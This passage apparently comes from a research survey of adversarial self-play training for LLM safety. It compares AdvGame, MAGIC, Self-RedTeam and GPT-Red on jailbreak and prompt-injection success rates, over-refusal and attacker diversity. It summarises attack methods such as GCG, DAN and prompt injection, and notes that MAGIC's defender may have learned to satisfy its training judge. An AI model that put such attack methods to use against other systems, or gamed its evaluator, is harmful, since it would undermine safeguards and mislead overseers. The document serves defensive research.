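AdvGame is much safer and more useful than Self-RedTeam here, but separating the players explains only part of the difference. The version in the last row, which is the closest to Self-RedTeam, keeps the separate models and rewards but drops the pairwise comparisons. It improves on Self-RedTeam by only 1.9 points on HarmBench, but by almost 19 on WildJailbreak. Within AdvGame, keeping the attacker fixed hurts results less than changing the judge or removing the moving average.

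AdvGame worked less well on Llama 3.1. The model answered 69.9% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%, and DAN attacks still succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam. Three other defenses kept the DAN success rate at 1% or less, but they refused even more of the harmless prompts.

AdvGame also protects best against attacks that resemble its own attacker's. On Qwen, PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time against AdvGame and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. But GCG, which uses the model's gradients to build unreadable strings, succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's attacker is trained to stay close to readable text, so few such strings appeared in the defender's training.

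### MAGIC

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, describe the game as a sequence. The attacker sends a prompt and the defender sees it before answering, so the defender's answer becomes the inner problem:

$$\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_D(x,y)\big]\ \text{ for every } x,\qquad \rho^*\in\arg\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_A(x,y)\big]$$

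Game theorists call this solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires the best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

This gives a stronger theorem than the one behind Self-RedTeam, which constrains only the average reward when the defender's answers are random. That theorem allows a defender that gives a safe answer with reward 1 half the time and an unsafe answer with reward −1 the other half, because the average is zero. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender gives only answers with the highest possible reward. If refusing always gives a reward of at least zero, every answer the defender might give is safe.

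However, the theorem assumes that the defender already answers every prompt as well as possible, which is most of what a developer wants to achieve. A real developer releases one set of parameters, and attackers then search for prompts that exploit the model, so this is the same Stackelberg game as in image classification. The order of moves makes no difference for a defender that can choose the best answer to each prompt separately, but it can matter for a network with limited capacity.

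In MAGIC, the attacker first learns from examples of 20 rewriting strategies. The two models then take turns training for 15 steps each while the other is frozen, starting with the defender and continuing for 200 steps. A frozen attacker still writes new prompts at every step, so the defender never trains on a fixed set of attacks, unlike the defender in Balcan and colleagues' turn-taking. But the attacker can't adapt to the defender's changes until its next turn. The rewards are zero-sum except for a small bonus when the attacker follows the required format.

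On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 70.1% to 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. The model still answered 96.8% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Its AlpacaEval 2 score barely changed, but the 14B model's score fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

These safety figures depend heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both to give rewards in training and to score most of the tests. On HarmBench's plain requests, the original 7B model gave harmful answers 25.0% of the time according to Qwen3Guard and 25.6% in a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge. For MAGIC, the two figures were 1.9% and 13.4%. MAGIC's defender may have learned to satisfy the judge it trained with, but Self-RedTeam, which trained with a different judge, shows a similar increase, from 4.7% to 19.4%. Differences between the two test setups may explain part of these increases.

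### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

Each of the three papers compares its full method with a simpler version in which the attacker does not learn or is missing. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the simpler version first in each pair. The papers used different judges, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Simpler version | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Usefulness |
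|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | No attacker | 56.6% / 48.9% | 99.2% / 97.9% of harmless prompts answered |
| AdvGame | Attacker learns only the output format | 16.6% / 8.5% | 61.8 / 61.3 on Arena-Hard |
| MAGIC | Attacker frozen after its initial training | 12.7% / 19.8% | 91.6% / 96.8% of harmless prompts answered |

AdvGame provides the clearest evidence for using an attacker that learns. Compared with training against a fixed attacker, attack success halves and usefulness hardly changes. However, the fixed attacker is a weak opponent because it never learned to jailbreak models.

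Training against MAGIC's frozen attacker, which had already learned to attack, produced a safer but less useful model than full MAGIC did. The safer model scored 23.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.2% for full MAGIC, and refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous. Full MAGIC may refuse fewer of these questions because its attacker keeps learning and gets better at making harmless requests look dangerous, which teaches the defender not to refuse based on appearance alone. To isolate the effect on safety, researchers would need to compare models that refuse harmless prompts equally often.

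OpenAI ran a much larger version of this kind of training in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). It trained an attacker mainly on prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or a file. The attacker can try out drafts on the current defender before submitting one. It earns a reward for causing a valid failure, the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, and both then update. *GPT-Red* compared defenders trained against different attackers and reports that self-play improved robustness on held-out tests.

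OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. Unlike a fixed set of old prompts, GPT-Red can test and revise its attacks on a new model. It also breaks models it did not train against. A developer can therefore train the attacker's general skill separately from the defender, but the search for a model's weaknesses still has to involve that model. Wallace and colleagues say robustness remains far from solved.

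### When attacks become too similar

A defender learns little from an attacker that keeps sending the same kind of prompt. The formula for the best attacker shows why attackers repeat themselves. If two prompts are equally likely under the reference model but one has an average reward 0.3 higher, the best attacker under AdvGame's penalty weight of β = 0.1 sends that prompt e³ (about 20) times as often. MAGIC sets the penalty to zero, so its ideal attacker would send only the prompts with the highest reward.

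A defender that is also learning counteracts this by blocking the attacker's favorite method. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) found a similar effect using its own diversity score. The full method scored 0.588, compared with 0.514 without an explicit penalty on repetition and 0.156 without co-training.

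However, co-training doesn't always preserve variety. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also alternates between training the attacker and the defender, and Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the loss of diversity reported for that method. Tava trained a 14B Qwen attacker against a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini, and measured how much the attacks on the same request differed from each other. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, three runs kept only 61% to 63% of the original spread, although in two of them the spread had first risen well above its starting level. Over the same period, attack success against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, so a rising success rate doesn't rule out a loss of diversity. The experiment did not compare defenders trained on narrow and varied attacks, so it did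 not measure how much the narrowing weakens the defense.

*DACE* (2026), which builds on MAGIC, describes attackers that settle on a few successful strategies and defenders that lose their resistance to earlier attacks. This resembles the cycling in Balcan and colleagues' linear game. DACE rewards the attacker for using varied strategies and keeps a pool of past attacks for the defender to train on.

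Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training against each other on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved early on, then progressed more slowly as the defender adapted, and the results leveled off. They interpret this as an equilibrium. The leveling off is some evidence against strong cycling, but every attacker in the test came from the same training run. Attacks from outside that run still often succeeded. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack, succeeded against the MAGIC-trained 7B model 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0% against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge.
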